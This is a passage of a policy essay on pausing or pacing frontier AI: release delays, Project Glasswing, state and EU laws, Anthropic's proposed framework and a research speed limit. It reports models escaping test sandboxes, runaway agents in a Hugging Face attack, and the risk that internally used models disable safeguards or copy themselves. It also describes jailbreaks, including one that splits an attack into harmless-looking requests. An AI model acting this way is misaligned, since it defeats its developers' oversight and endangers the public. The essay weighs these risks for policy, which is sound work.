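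Of the proposals here, the MIRI treaty would do the most to stop dangerous progress if countries obeyed it. It is also the most demanding, because the two strongest rivals would have to give up their most valuable technology at the same time and let each other verify that they had. OpenAI's proposal and Amodei's plan require much less and could begin among a handful of American companies, but they would leave rivals free to catch up.

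### How close are the rivals?

On 3 December 2026, the best model with open weights was China's Kimi K3.1 Pro. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026), Sebastian Raschka calculated from benchmark scores that it was about three months behind the best closed models available to the public. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was about six months behind. The gap was larger in cybersecurity, where Epoch AI put it at six to seven months in October, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (2026).

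If the American leaders stopped and everyone else continued at the same rate, open-weight models would match the leaders' public models in general ability within about three months and in hacking by the middle of 2027. The true lead is probably longer, because the leading companies have stronger unreleased models. Followers that caught up would also have to make further advances themselves, which is slower than copying.

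Some of the followers' speed also comes from the leaders' models. In September 2026, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies of "industrial-scale" distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (Reuters, 2026) reports that an unnamed American official said Washington saw this as the main reason the gap had narrowed, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. The more distillation has helped rivals, the more they would slow down if the leaders stopped releasing better models.

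Amodei says that democratic countries must not let authoritarian states build powerful AI first. But he thinks the United States has enough of an advantage to take reasonable precautions, and he wants it to keep its export controls on chips. Mowshowitz reports that Amodei supports three bills on such controls: Match, AI Overwatch and Chip Security. In the race model, a longer lead gives the leader more room for caution, so there is a safety argument for the controls as well as a commercial one. Greater enmity reduces that room. If export controls doubled both the lead and the enmity, the leader would be exactly as careful as before, and an agreement might be harder to reach.

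Competition from China is therefore a weak reason to reject a pause of a few weeks, but it is a serious problem for a pause of a year unless China joins or the pause covers only some kinds of work.

### What governments have said

President Donald Trump's statements on AI risk and regulation have varied. In September 2026 he called fears that AI would destroy humanity a "hoax" (Associated Press, *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'*, 2026). By early November he did not mind guardrails, as long as they did not leave the country far behind China (Reuters, *Trump says AI risks can be managed*, 2026). Later that month he told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management, but that the United States opposed "any form of robust regulation" (Bloomberg, *Trump warns against robust regulations*, 2026). The vice president also prefers working with AI companies to regulating them (Robles,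 *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*, 2026).

Chinese officials have become more open about extreme risks. In November the Communist Party's theory journal, Qiushi, published *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?* (2026), an essay warning that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, called this the strongest language on the subject in such an authoritative outlet. The government also promised to speed up its AI legislation. Neither step commits China to slow down. The essay is not an offer to negotiate, but it makes it harder to argue that Chinese leaders would not understand the purpose of a treaty.

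Britain has offered to host the talks. On 30 November its prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (UK Prime Minister's Office, 2026) sets out his plan for a "Manchester Compact" during Britain's presidency of the G20 in 2027. It would cover human oversight, the disclosure of risks and incidents, and independent checks. Countries could accept these parts of a pacing agreement without agreeing to slow down.

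The most concrete step so far between the two largest powers is a hotline for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei notes the White House has established with China. It doesn't limit anyone's training, but during an incident like the Hugging Face attack it might stop one government from mistaking runaway agents for a deliberate assault by the other.

### The White House Accord and the call for a verified pact

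On 29 September 2026, Trump and the heads or senior executives of six companies signed the White House Accord on "Super Intelligence", Trump's current preferred term for AI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists the companies as Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. Several of the biggest had supported a slowdown earlier that month. Gibson (2026), in *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments*, reported that leaders of some of the world's largest AI companies had joined the call within two days of Amodei's first essay.

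The text is a single page headed "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", and webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) reproduces most of it. Each company commits to four layers of controls:

1. It monitors the abilities and alignment of its models during training and deployment, with attention to cyber, biological and chemical threats, and ensures that they do not hack or enter systems in unintended ways.
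2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the same thing.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of them and makes sure that the company deals with what they find.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to update their safety standards. The text says that, over time, it "may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations."

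These terms don't limit how fast or how far a company may go. They start from the principle that "every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely", which leaves each one to choose its own pace. They also don't require that the outside auditor have the same access as an employee. Trump called the accord "morally binding", and Mascellino points out that it creates no new regulatory requirements. Basu reports that Amodei called the accord only "a start", while David Sacks treated it as proof that the companies were accepting responsibility.

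The accord is still a useful base for a stronger agreement. It has the outside evaluators that a pacing agreement would need, and the companies could negotiate one at the regular meetings. Amodei warns that some of the most effective kinds of coordination are legally difficult and will need government support, presumably because competition law restricts agreements between rivals to hold back products. The White House has already brought the companies together, and it could provide that support if it changed its position.

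California Senate's *Lawmakers Behind State AI Safety Laws Call For Industry-Wide AI Safety Pact* announces a letter from state legislators Scott Wiener of California, Alex Bores of New York and Daniel Didech of Illinois, who wrote their states' AI safety laws. They called on frontier companies to set up a Mutually Agreed Pacing Framework immediately. The companies would negotiate it jointly, third parties would verify it, and it would hold back more powerful models until safety research caught up. The legislators were reacting to the Hugging Face attack and to the launch of GPT-6 Astra, the first OpenAI model to reach the company's own "critical" threshold for cyber ability.

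They wanted the companies to act without waiting for legislation or an international agreement. The leading American companies are only a few months apart, so a pact among them would address the rivalry that worries them most from week to week. Embedded evaluators could check compliance without a treaty. The pact could not safely last much longer than the companies' joint lead over everyone else. Before that lead ran out, Washington would have to bring in China, or the companies would have to resume development.

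## How does delaying release differ from delaying research?

A company that stops its research may fall behind its rivals. If it only delays releasing a finished model, it loses sales, but its staff can keep studying that model and building the next one. Rivals might therefore agree more readily to delay releases than to stop research. In 2023, the Israeli historian Yuval Noah Harari made a well-known case for delaying releases.

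### Harari's case for holding back release

Harari signed the Future of Life Institute's letter, which asked for a pause in training, but his argument was mostly about release. In *AI And The Future Of Humanity*, a talk from the spring of 2023, he called on governments to ban the release of any more "revolutionary AI tools" until developers had made them safe, but said he did not want to stop all research. He pointed out that drug companies cannot sell a new medicine without rigorous safety checks, and that a laboratory may study a virus but may not release it to impress shareholders. Harari, Harris and Raskin (2023) had made both comparisons that March in *You Can Have the Blue Pill or the Red Pill*, where they argued that systems as powerful as GPT-4 should not enter billions of lives faster than cultures can absorb them. In The Economist, as the economics site Econlib noted, Harari asked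 for an equivalent of the Food and Drug Administration, the US agency that approves medicines.

At a United Nations summit in July, he explained why he would not delay research. He said an arms-race mentality makes development very hard to stop, but a sophisticated system is "less dangerous" while it stays in the laboratory, according to The Sociable's *While we are learning to use AI* (2023).

Harari also thought that rushing deployment would make democracies lose to dictatorships, although others feared that slowing down would. Democracy is a conversation, he argued, and it breaks down if people cannot tell whether they are talking to a person or a machine. An authoritarian government can contain the resulting chaos more easily than an open society can. Fortune (2023) quotes him as saying that dictatorships might "manage somehow, but not democracies". Once the conversation has broken down,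 citizens can no longer use it to agree on rules for AI.

This argument covers only the effects of AI on a country's own public life. It leaves open whether a country that researched more slowly would fall behind in weapons or industry, which may be another reason Harari exempted research. Foreign models can also flood a democracy with text even if it holds back its own companies' products. Harari may yet be right about the danger, but the breakdown has not come as fast as he feared. Companies have released many stronger models since 2023, and voters and legislators in democracies are still arguing about AI and passing laws on it.

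The comparison with medicines has become more common. In June 2026 Amodei said that cars, airplanes or drugs were the best analogy for AI, and that governments should be able to block the deployment of dangerous models, according to the Miami Herald's *Anthropic CEO says government should be able to block new models* (2026).

But an AI model can act during its own tests, whereas a medicine does nothing until somebody takes it. The virus is a better comparison because viruses do escape from laboratories, but a virus in a freezer does not help anyone design a more dangerous one. Harari himself said in his talk that AI, unlike nuclear weapons, can produce more powerful versions of itself. That is a reason to worry about research, and a ban on release does not address it.

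### Which harms depend on release

| Harm | While the developer holds the model back | Once it releases the model |
|---|---|---|
| Fraud and manipulation | Prevented, as far as the new model is concerned | Arrives, unless safeguards stop it |
| Job loss | Postponed | Arrives almost in full |
| Help with cyberattacks | Postponed | Smaller, if defenders have fixed enough flaws |
| Help with biological weapons | Postponed | Depends mostly on safeguards |
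| Theft of the weights | Untouched | Untouched |
| Loss of control | Mostly untouched | More copies at work in more places |

Fraudsters get no help from a model that the public cannot use, though they still have the older ones. In the comments on Econlib, one reader doubted that AI would make much difference to propaganda, because the limit is people's attention rather than the supply of text. Another described text-message scams in which the swindler chats with a victim for weeks to build trust, a lot of labour that a chatbot could take over. This example suggests that fraud would grow faster than mass persuasion, since the scammer has already found a victim who answers.

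A delay does lasting good only against the harms that somebody works on in the meantime. Anthropic held back models of Claude Fable 5's class for two months, then released Fable 5 in June 2026 with new classifiers, separate AI systems that detect dangerous requests and pass them to a weaker model. The classifiers cover cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and attempts at distillation, but not mass manipulation, the harm that worried Harari most.

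Job loss is the clearest case of a harm that a delay only postpones. Safety testing cannot remove this harm, because a model that works well can replace more labour than one that works badly. The payments company Stripe told Anthropic that Fable 5 had made a change across a huge codebase in one day that would have taken a team more than two months by hand. Workers and governments could use a delay to prepare, but a few weeks would not help much.

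Delaying a model's release can permanently reduce the harm from cyberattacks, because people can fix software flaws in the meantime, and no attacker can use a fixed flaw, whichever model they have. Biological defenses such as vaccines and better screening of DNA orders would take much longer than a typical delay, so safety after release depends on the developer's own filters. Anthropic has made Fable 5's filters deliberately broad, and most requests about biology and chemistry go to the weaker model.

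Delaying release does not protect a model's weights from theft, because they are worth stealing as soon as training has produced them. A thief could also run the model without the classifiers, which run alongside it. Delaying release does prevent distillation, though, because rivals cannot get the model's answers to train on.

### Harm before anyone outside has the model

The attack on Hugging Face happened during a test, so a ban on release would not have prevented it. Such escapes have also occurred in more controlled tests. Kovacs (2026), in *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes*, reported that in controlled tests Anthropic's new model was less likely to break out of its sandbox, the sealed environment in which testers run it. That is an improvement, but testers still have to plan for escapes.

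Internal use can be more dangerous than release in one respect. Customers usually give a model access to their own files, while staff at an AI company may give it access to the company's source code and infrastructure, which it could use to disable safeguards or copy itself. Classifiers that screen customers' requests offer little protection against this, because the model could do it without anyone asking for anything harmful. Release adds a different danger because far more copies run in places the developer does not control.

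Research also continues while a release is delayed. Anthropic began using an early version of Claude Mythos Preview for security work in February 2026, according to its dashboard of software flaws found by its models (Anthropic, 2026). It announced the model at least five weeks later, on 7 April, and the public had no model of similar ability until 9 June. Anthropic's protein designers have since used the related Mythos 5 to speed up parts of drug design about tenfold. If staff get similar help with AI research, as Anthropic's internal polls suggest, the company's research keeps accelerating while customers wait for the release.

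A short delay in release might speed up research a little, because chips that would have served customers could be used for experiments. A long delay would probably slow research down, because sales and investors pay for the next training run, and a company that could not sell its best models for years would struggle to justify the expense. A ban on release can therefore limit research too, but it takes much longer to do so than a direct limit.

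Amodei suggested waiting 60 to 90 days before using a new model in AI research, without delaying its release. This is nearly the reverse of what Harari wanted. It would not stop criminals from misusing the model, but it addresses recursive self-improvement, which Harari's proposal does not. A developer worried about both dangers could combine the two waits, although its expensive model would then sit almost idle.

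### GPT-2 in 2019

OpenAI made the first famous attempt to delay a language model's release. On 14 February 2019 it announced GPT-2, which wrote unusually fluent text for its time, but it published only a small version with 124 million parameters. It feared that people would use the full model, which had 1.5 billion parameters, to produce deceptive or abusive text on a large scale. It released larger versions in May and August, and the full model on 5 November. Because anyone could download the weights, OpenAI could not have taken back a version that proved harmful.

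OpenAI and outside researchers used the nine months to study misuse. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute found that extremists could adapt GPT-2 to write propaganda for their ideologies. Cornell University researchers asked people to rate the credibility of the model's text out of 10. The full model scored 6.91, barely more than the 6.72 scored by the version already public, so waiting longer offered little protection. OpenAI also built a detector that recognised the full model's text about 95 percent of the time. By November, the company had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

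It is hard to give the delay much credit for that. GPT-2 may have been too weak to be worth misusing, as many critics said at the time. In August, two graduate students from Brown University also published their own copy of the full-sized model, trained with about $50,000 worth of cloud computing. The delay therefore kept a model of that size from the public for about six months, rather than nine.

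OpenAI continued its research while it released GPT-2 in stages. In May 2020, little more than six months after the last stage, it presented GPT-3, which had more than 100 times as many parameters.

### Claude Mythos Preview in 2026

Mythos Preview was a stronger case for delay, because the danger was already measurable. The model was exceptionally good at finding flaws in software and writing exploits, programs that use those flaws to attack. Anthropic withheld it from the public and gave it to about 50 organisations that build or defend important software, in a programme called Project Glasswing. Willison (2026), an outside developer, agreed in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me* that the industry needed time to prepare.

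A handful of people in a private online forum got access to Mythos on the day of the announcement despite the restriction, according to Arab News' *Anthropic’s Mythos model accessed by unauthorized users, Bloomberg News reports* (2026). Fortune (2026) reports that one of them worked for a contractor to Anthropic, and that the group guessed the model's location using information from an earlier leak. They apparently did not use it for cyberattacks. Because they had not stolen the model's weights, Anthropic could still shut them out, but a hostile group could have done a lot of harm first.

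During the delay, Anthropic's partners looked for flaws in their own software while Anthropic built the safeguards for a public version.

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the partners found more than 10,000 serious flaws in about a month. Mozilla found and fixed 271 in one version of its Firefox browser, more than ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with an older Claude model. According to The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026), Anthropic later put the partners' total for April to July at no fewer than 129,000 verified flaws, based on a survey of some of the partners. Outsiders cannot tell how many of these flaws the partners have repaired.

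Progress was much slower in open-source software, which anyone may use and volunteers often maintain. Anthropic scanned this code itself, and the November edition of its dashboard (Anthropic, 2026) allows a comparison with May.

| Open-source flaws | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Found by Claude models, mostly unchecked | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
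| Patched, as far as Anthropic knows | 97 | 629 |

Between the two dates, maintainers patched 532 flaws, or about 23 a week, while Anthropic reported nearly seven times as many. At that rate, they would need almost four years to clear the remaining 4,458 reports. The real backlog is smaller because some reports are wrong and Anthropic misses some fixes. But some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down because they could not keep up.

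The programme's budget did not match this bottleneck very well. The Linux Foundation's *Introducing Project Glasswing* lists up to $100 million in credits for using Anthropic's models and $4 million in donations to open-source organisations. The credits helped people find more flaws, but maintainers lacked the time to check and repair them.

Patrick Garrity, a researcher at the security company VulnCheck, is the programme's most persistent critic. In *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), he counts only 217 flaws marked as fixed in Anthropic's public ledger, and only 15 new fixes since September. His count is lower than Anthropic's 629, perhaps because the ledger withholds details until a disclosure deadline has passed. Poireault (2026) writes in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* that Daniel Stenberg, who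 maintains the widely used program cURL, had received 45 reports from Anthropic. Of the 34 he had analysed, 19 were not vulnerabilities and six were confirmed as minor ones.

So the delay probably helped large companies, which can pay staff to fix their own code, much more than it helped volunteers. Nobody knows how many attacks the delay prevented. Garrity found that attackers had exploited only two of the flaws credited to Anthropic, but this could mean that defenders fixed the rest in time or that most were never very useful to attackers.

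Anthropic released Fable 5 nine weeks after announcing Mythos Preview, when the repairs were nowhere near finished, because it thought its safeguards were ready. In a paid contest, outsiders had spent more than 1,000 hours without finding a universal jailbreak, a trick that defeats the safeguards across many kinds of request. The UK's AI Security Institute had made some progress towards one in a brief test. Anthropic accepted that somebody would probably succeed eventually, and aimed to make this slow and costly enough that it could catch the attacker first.

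Three days after the release, the US government issued an export-control order that barred all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, from using Fable 5 and its less restricted twin, Mythos 5. Anthropic had to switch both models off for everyone. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the company said it understood that the reason was a narrow jailbreak, which amounted to asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws. It argued that other public models could find the same flaws without a jailbreak, and that this standard would stop nearly all new releases. Anthropic later restored access. The company and the government had never agreed on how safe a model must be, and nine weeks of waiting had not changed that.

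Defenders had limited time in any case. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) predicted on 2 June that many other developers would have similar models within 6 to 12 months and might release them without safeguards. Epoch AI's estimate that open-weight models trail by six to seven months in cybersecurity suggests an even earlier date. If that estimate counts restricted models, anyone could have downloaded an equivalent of Mythos Preview by about November, which would have given defenders roughly half a year's head start. That was long enough for Mozilla to fix hundreds of flaws, but slower organisations face exploits that can be written quickly. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reports that in a recent test, Mythos needed 31 minutes to write an exploit for a Windows flaw that was already public.

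### The case against keeping models private

If companies continue research but release nothing, the most powerful systems belong to a handful of people whom nobody else can check. Pierre Lemieux, an economist, raised a related objection to Harari on Econlib in 2023. He argued that a state with control over AI would be more likely to use it against disobedient citizens than to protect them from it, and that the risk is much lower if individuals, companies and governments all share the technology. Lemieux was worried about the state, but a company could also abuse powerful systems that it kept to itself.

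The lead grows with the speed of progress as well as with the length of the delay:

public's lag in ability = yearly rate of improvement × length of the delay in years

If models improve twice as fast, a nine-week delay leaves the public as far behind as an eighteen-week delay used to. A fixed waiting period that might have been harmless in 2023 therefore gives the developer a larger advantage each time progress speeds up.

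Selected access spreads that advantage to a few more organisations, but the developer still chooses them. Project Glasswing's first partners included Amazon, Apple, Google, Microsoft and the bank JPMorgan Chase. Anthropic added about 150 organisations in June, and estimated that hundreds of thousands would eventually need such tools. By October it had three levels of access for vetted security teams. In a test of 50 hacking tasks on its Opus 5.5 model, the safeguards blocked all 50 for ordinary users, 46 for teams with the lowest level of vetted access, and none for approved attack testers. These levels make sense for keeping criminals out, but they also let a private company decide who may test a bank's defenses and with which tools.

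Secrecy is also a problem for Harari's own argument, which depends on citizens being able to discuss AI and agree on rules. People can hardly debate systems they have never heard of. Most politicians took up the subject only after the public had tried ChatGPT, and they might have taken much longer if OpenAI had not released it.

But a developer can hold back a model without hiding it. Anthropic published a long system card for Mythos Preview on the day it announced the model, and the news started a wide public discussion. Outsiders knew least in the weeks before the announcement, when staff were already using an early version. Requiring developers to announce a model when internal use begins would remove much of this ignorance, though it would not reduce the company's lead.

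Outsiders can sometimes check a secret later, too. For each flaw in its ledger, Anthropic publishes a hash, a short code computed from the full description. If anyone changes the description, the code no longer matches. So when Anthropic reveals a flaw, anybody can confirm that the details are the ones it originally recorded. A company could record safety test results in the same way and release them once they were no longer dangerous. But it could still leave an embarrassing result out of the ledger, and probably only someone with inside access would notice.

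## How would a legally regulated pause work?

Anthropic decided for itself how long to hold back Mythos Preview. It then released Fable 5, and three days later the US government had the model switched off, using export-control powers that Congress had not written for that purpose. A law on pauses would settle in advance who may make such decisions, on what grounds, and how a company can get a stop lifted.

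### The parts of such a law

A law that can stop AI work has to answer seven questions:

1. Whom does it cover? It can pick out models by their training compute or abilities, or companies by their size.
2. What triggers a stop? It could be a large training run, a failed test, an accident, or simply the passing of the law.
3. Who does the testing: the developer, a private evaluator or a government laboratory?
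4. How long does the stop last?
5. What ends it?
6. Who can appeal, and how fast does a court have to answer?
7. What happens to a company that carries on regardless?

It is hard to define which models a pause would cover. Legislators like to use training compute because a company knows the figure before a training run begins. But as algorithms improve, equally capable models need less compute and fall below a fixed threshold. Lawfare raises the broader concern that the definitions in many bills may not fit future models at all.

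The Carnegie Endowment (2025) would rather the law covered companies, such as those that spend more than a certain amount a year on AI research or compute. Such a law would still apply to a big developer that had learned to train dangerous models cheaply, but not to a small firm that had copied one.

### Which laws can already stop a release?

The three American state laws on frontier AI rely on publicity. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework, report critical safety incidents within 15 days and protect whistleblowers, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, puts similar duties on developers that earn more than $500 million a year, but gives them only 72 hours to report an incident. Illinois's SB 315, which takes effect at the same time, is the first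 state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, beginning in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). Although a bad audit would embarrass a company, officials could not use it to block a release.

These laws deal only with catastrophes. SB 53 and a California Assembly bill analysis both define a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage. The definition does not cover ordinary fraud or job loss.

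The penalties are small. A first violation in New York costs at most $1 million, less than a day's revenue for even the smallest company the law covers. The reports can also come too late to interrupt an attack. The attack on Hugging Face lasted only a few days, so even a report filed within 72 hours could have arrived after it was over.

SB 53 places a weak legal limit on releases by requiring large developers to follow the safety frameworks they publish. If a developer's framework rules out releasing a model above some level of danger, releasing it anyway breaks the law. The limit is weak because developers write their own frameworks and can change them.

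Stricter state bills have mostly failed. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison by the Center for Strategic and International Studies that runs to June 2026, concludes that the bills that became law were modest and mirrored what the industry already does. In 2024, Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed California's SB 1047, which would have forbidden developers to release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm.

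The European Union's AI Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses a systemic risk. The developer must notify the European Commission, test the model, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. The Commission can tell a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. If the developer refuses, the Commission can fine it up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These powers apply only to the European market, so a company could keep selling the model elsewhere.

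The US government tests models before release, but only if the developer agrees. The White House finished a framework for voluntary tests of models' hacking ability in August 2026, according to Piracy Monitor's *US framework finalized, for testing AI platforms’ ability to run cyber attacks*. A company cannot formally fail these tests, but it has good reason to cooperate, because that summer officials made OpenAI delay the full release of GPT-5.6 and took Fable 5 off the market.

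| Law or scheme | Main duties | Can officials stop a release? |
|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Publish a safety framework and follow it; report incidents within 15 days | No |
| New York, RAISE Act | Publish a safety framework; report incidents within 72 hours | No |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Similar, with annual outside audits from 2028 | No |
| European Union, AI Act | Notify the Commission; test; reduce risks; report incidents | Yes, within the EU |
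| US federal testing | None, since the tests are voluntary | Not through the tests, though officials have used export controls |

### Amodei's plan of June 2026

Amodei used to favour laws like California's. In 2023 and 2024, he writes, nobody knew what form the dangers would take, so a stricter law might have created pointless duties and missed the real risks. Mythos Preview persuaded him that the risks had arrived. In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), he called for an agency like the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies aircraft in the United States. Developers would have to submit frontier models to outside testing, and the government could block or reverse the release of a model that failed.

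Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026) proposes more detailed rules. They would apply to a developer whose models take more than 10^25 operations to train and that either earns more than $500 million a year from AI or spends more than $1 billion a year on AI research. The rules would cover four risks: biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control, and automated AI research that could make the other three worse. The developer would test for these risks itself and publish a report at least every six months, and an independent evaluator would then publish a review of the report.

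An agency could step in on any of four grounds:

1. The developer has not completed or published the required reports or evaluation.
2. The evaluator was not qualified or not independent enough.
3. The evaluator did not get enough time or access.
4. The developer or the evaluator found that a model, as deployed, poses a significant risk of catastrophe even with its safeguards.

The agency could then seek fines, or bar the developer from deploying more models until it fixes the fault. In extreme cases, the agency could restrict models already in use. Penalties for breaking the reporting rules would grow with the developer's worldwide revenue and repeated violations.

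Anthropic's framework is looser than aviation regulation, which bars an airline from carrying passengers in a new type of aircraft until the FAA has certified it. The framework does not clearly require the agency to approve a model before its release. The developer has to publish a system card when it deploys a model widely, and the fourth ground refers to models "as deployed", so the first dangerous model might reach the public before the agency acted. Anthropic calls these provisions a range of options, and a legislature could easily write a stricter version.

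OpenAI had published its own proposal eight days earlier. The evaluator in that proposal cannot block a deployment, as the Institute for Security and Technology (2026) points out, and most of the institutions the proposal depends on do not exist yet. Under a plan that the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) published in August, private evaluators may help examine models, but only the government imposes binding consequences. Developers would also report confidentially to the government each quarter on how far they have automated AI research, and within four business days of any material change.

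Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted that Anthropic's plan would revive accusations of regulatory capture. The thresholds would exempt a start-up with $50 million in revenue and a modest research budget. But a growing company would take on all the duties at once when it crossed them, while competing with rivals that already had compliance departments.

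### One model at the gate

Suppose a large company trains a model called Heron under a strict version of Anthropic's scheme, in which nobody may release a covered model until the agency has decided. The model, the dates and the findings are invented.

The company plans a training run of 8 × 10^25 operations, so it knows beforehand that the law will cover Heron. If the law only controls release, the company can train the model, give it to staff and let it write code for months before it has to tell anyone. Critics who think controls on release come too late can point to the Hugging Face attack, which happened during a test. Amodei's principles of November 2026 would apply earlier, and Constantin reports that companies would have to assess the risks each time they start to train a frontier model or deploy one internally. So Heron's developer notifies the agency before training and again before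 staff begin to use the model.

Training ends on day 0. For the next 30 days the company runs its own tests on the four risks. It reports that Heron is its best model yet at finding flaws in software, but that the classifiers blocked every hacking request in the test set.

An outside evaluator arrives on day 31. The company would like to choose one who asks few questions, which Anthropic calls "evaluator shopping" in its framework. Anthropic suggests that the government rate evaluators and assign good ones at random, and that the industry pay them from a common fund. Aviation shows why independence matters, as when the FAA let Boeing's own employees do much of the work of certifying the 737 MAX, and 346 people died in two crashes before regulators worldwide had grounded it.

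The evaluator gets the unredacted risk report, access to Heron and the right to question staff. After 30 days she finds that Heron will write a working attack if a user splits the job into small requests that look harmless. The company had missed this because it tested each request separately.

She will have missed things too. Fable 5 had held up well in a long contest for outside testers, yet the government objected to a jailbreak within three days of the model's release. An evaluator who tests a few copies of Heron also learns little about what 1,200 of them might do together. A pass means that competent people looked for certain dangers for a month and did not find them. The agency needs the power to reverse a release as well as to block it, but it cannot reverse the release of open weights.

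The agency has 15 days to decide. The evaluator's finding falls under the fourth ground, so the agency forbids the release on day 75. If she had found nothing but the agency's own engineers had remained suspicious, Anthropic's framework might have kept the agency from acting. As one safeguard against abuse, the framework proposes that the agency may act only on the listed violations, never on its own assessment of the risk. This protects a company from a hostile official, but it also means the agency can't block a release over a danger the evaluator missed unless it can fault the way she worked.

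Heron's developer has to know which standard the model failed to meet. Anthropic could not be sure of this with Fable 5, because it and the government had never agreed on a standard. Some secrecy is necessary, since publishing test questions about biological weapons would help people who want to build such weapons, and a developer could train its model to pass the test. But an agency can publish the level of risk it will accept and the procedure it follows while keeping the questions secret.

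The company may also suspect a political motive. In February 2026 the Trump administration designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk and barred it from selling to the government, after Anthropic objected to the use of its models in autonomous weapons. Piracy Monitor notes that some people saw this as revenge. In August a federal court in California found that a parallel designation was unconstitutional retaliation, but in September an appeals court upheld the original one by two votes to one, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026).

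Those rulings took six or seven months. A leading AI company that won its appeal after that long would already have lost its lead. The quick court review is therefore the most useful safeguard in Anthropic's framework. The framework also suggests that the agency could be required to sue for any remedy, with temporary orders allowed only where a catastrophe is imminent. Under that rule, a president who wanted to punish a company would have to persuade a judge.

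Heron's developer does not appeal. It trains a classifier that examines a series of requests together, the evaluator repeats her attack, which now fails, and the agency allows the release on day 100. The delay is long enough to erase a typical lead over a rival, but domestic rivals must pass the same review. Foreign competitors are exempt, at least until they want to sell in the United States.

### Waiting before a model helps to build the next

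Heron's staff could have been using it to design its successor for most of those 100 days. The November principles address this with a separate rule. The five principles are risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, and pacing of the frontier in general. Amodei offers them as an early outline for a federal law.

The speed limit that Dario Amodei proposes is a waiting period. He would bar a model with significantly greater abilities from work on improving future frontier models for perhaps 60 to 90 days (quoted in Häggström, 2026, *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*). The wait is meant to separate routine uses of AI, such as writing code to filter data, from a model building its successor with no human involvement or understanding. Companies have used models for routine jobs for years,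 and Amodei does not want to forbid that, but he thinks no company should allow the second. An agency could make the wait much longer.

The wait would slow a company by fewer days than it lasts, because staff would carry on with the previous model. If the new model would make research *r* times as fast as the old one does, then

days lost = length of the wait × (1 − 1/*r*)

| How fast research goes with the new model | 14-day wait | 60-day wait | 90-day wait |
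|---|---|---|---|
| 1.25 times as fast as before | 3 days | 12 days | 18 days |
| 2 times | 7 days | 30 days | 45 days |
| 5 times | 11 days | 48 days | 72 days |

The rule therefore slows progress only a little while each model is slightly better at research than the last, and slows it most when self-improvement takes off, which is desirable in a speed limit. The delay could also be more valuable than one would expect from its length if evaluators spend it examining the model before it is used to develop the next one.

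Anthropic is trying a 14-day version on itself, and The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that the wait may grow. Häggström considers 14 days hopelessly short. He calculates that even if people lose control only after six more generations of Claude, and nothing happens during the waits, the waits would gain 6 × 14 = 84 days. If each model doubles the speed of research, the formula above gives half of that. Six waits of 90 days would gain at most a year and a half.

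Häggström also criticizes Amodei for being unwilling to adopt the longer wait unless his competitors do. He argues that a company on course to destroy the world has to take any chance to delay that, whatever anyone else does. This is hard to dispute if you accept his estimate of the danger. For everyone else, companies' reluctance to wait alone is a reason to put the rule in a law, which would bind Anthropic, OpenAI and Google at the same time.

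The rule would have at least two weak points. A company could avoid it by improving its models in many small steps, none of them "significantly" better than the one before. If Heron went on sale during the wait, customers could also use it for their own AI research. Unless Heron's developer checked what its customers were doing, a rival might get 90 days of help from Heron that the developer had to do without.

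### The Sanders-Casar bill

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar want to stop AI development before writing the rules for it. The main provisions of their Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, introduced on 23 September 2026, would permanently ban superintelligence, pause advanced AI development, and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence.

According to *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026), the ban covers systems that outperform people in most domains or tasks, and systems that can plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. The wording matters because an early summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* (Sanders and Casar), included systems that merely match people "across a broad range of domains or tasks", and a prosecutor could argue that the best models of 2026 already do.

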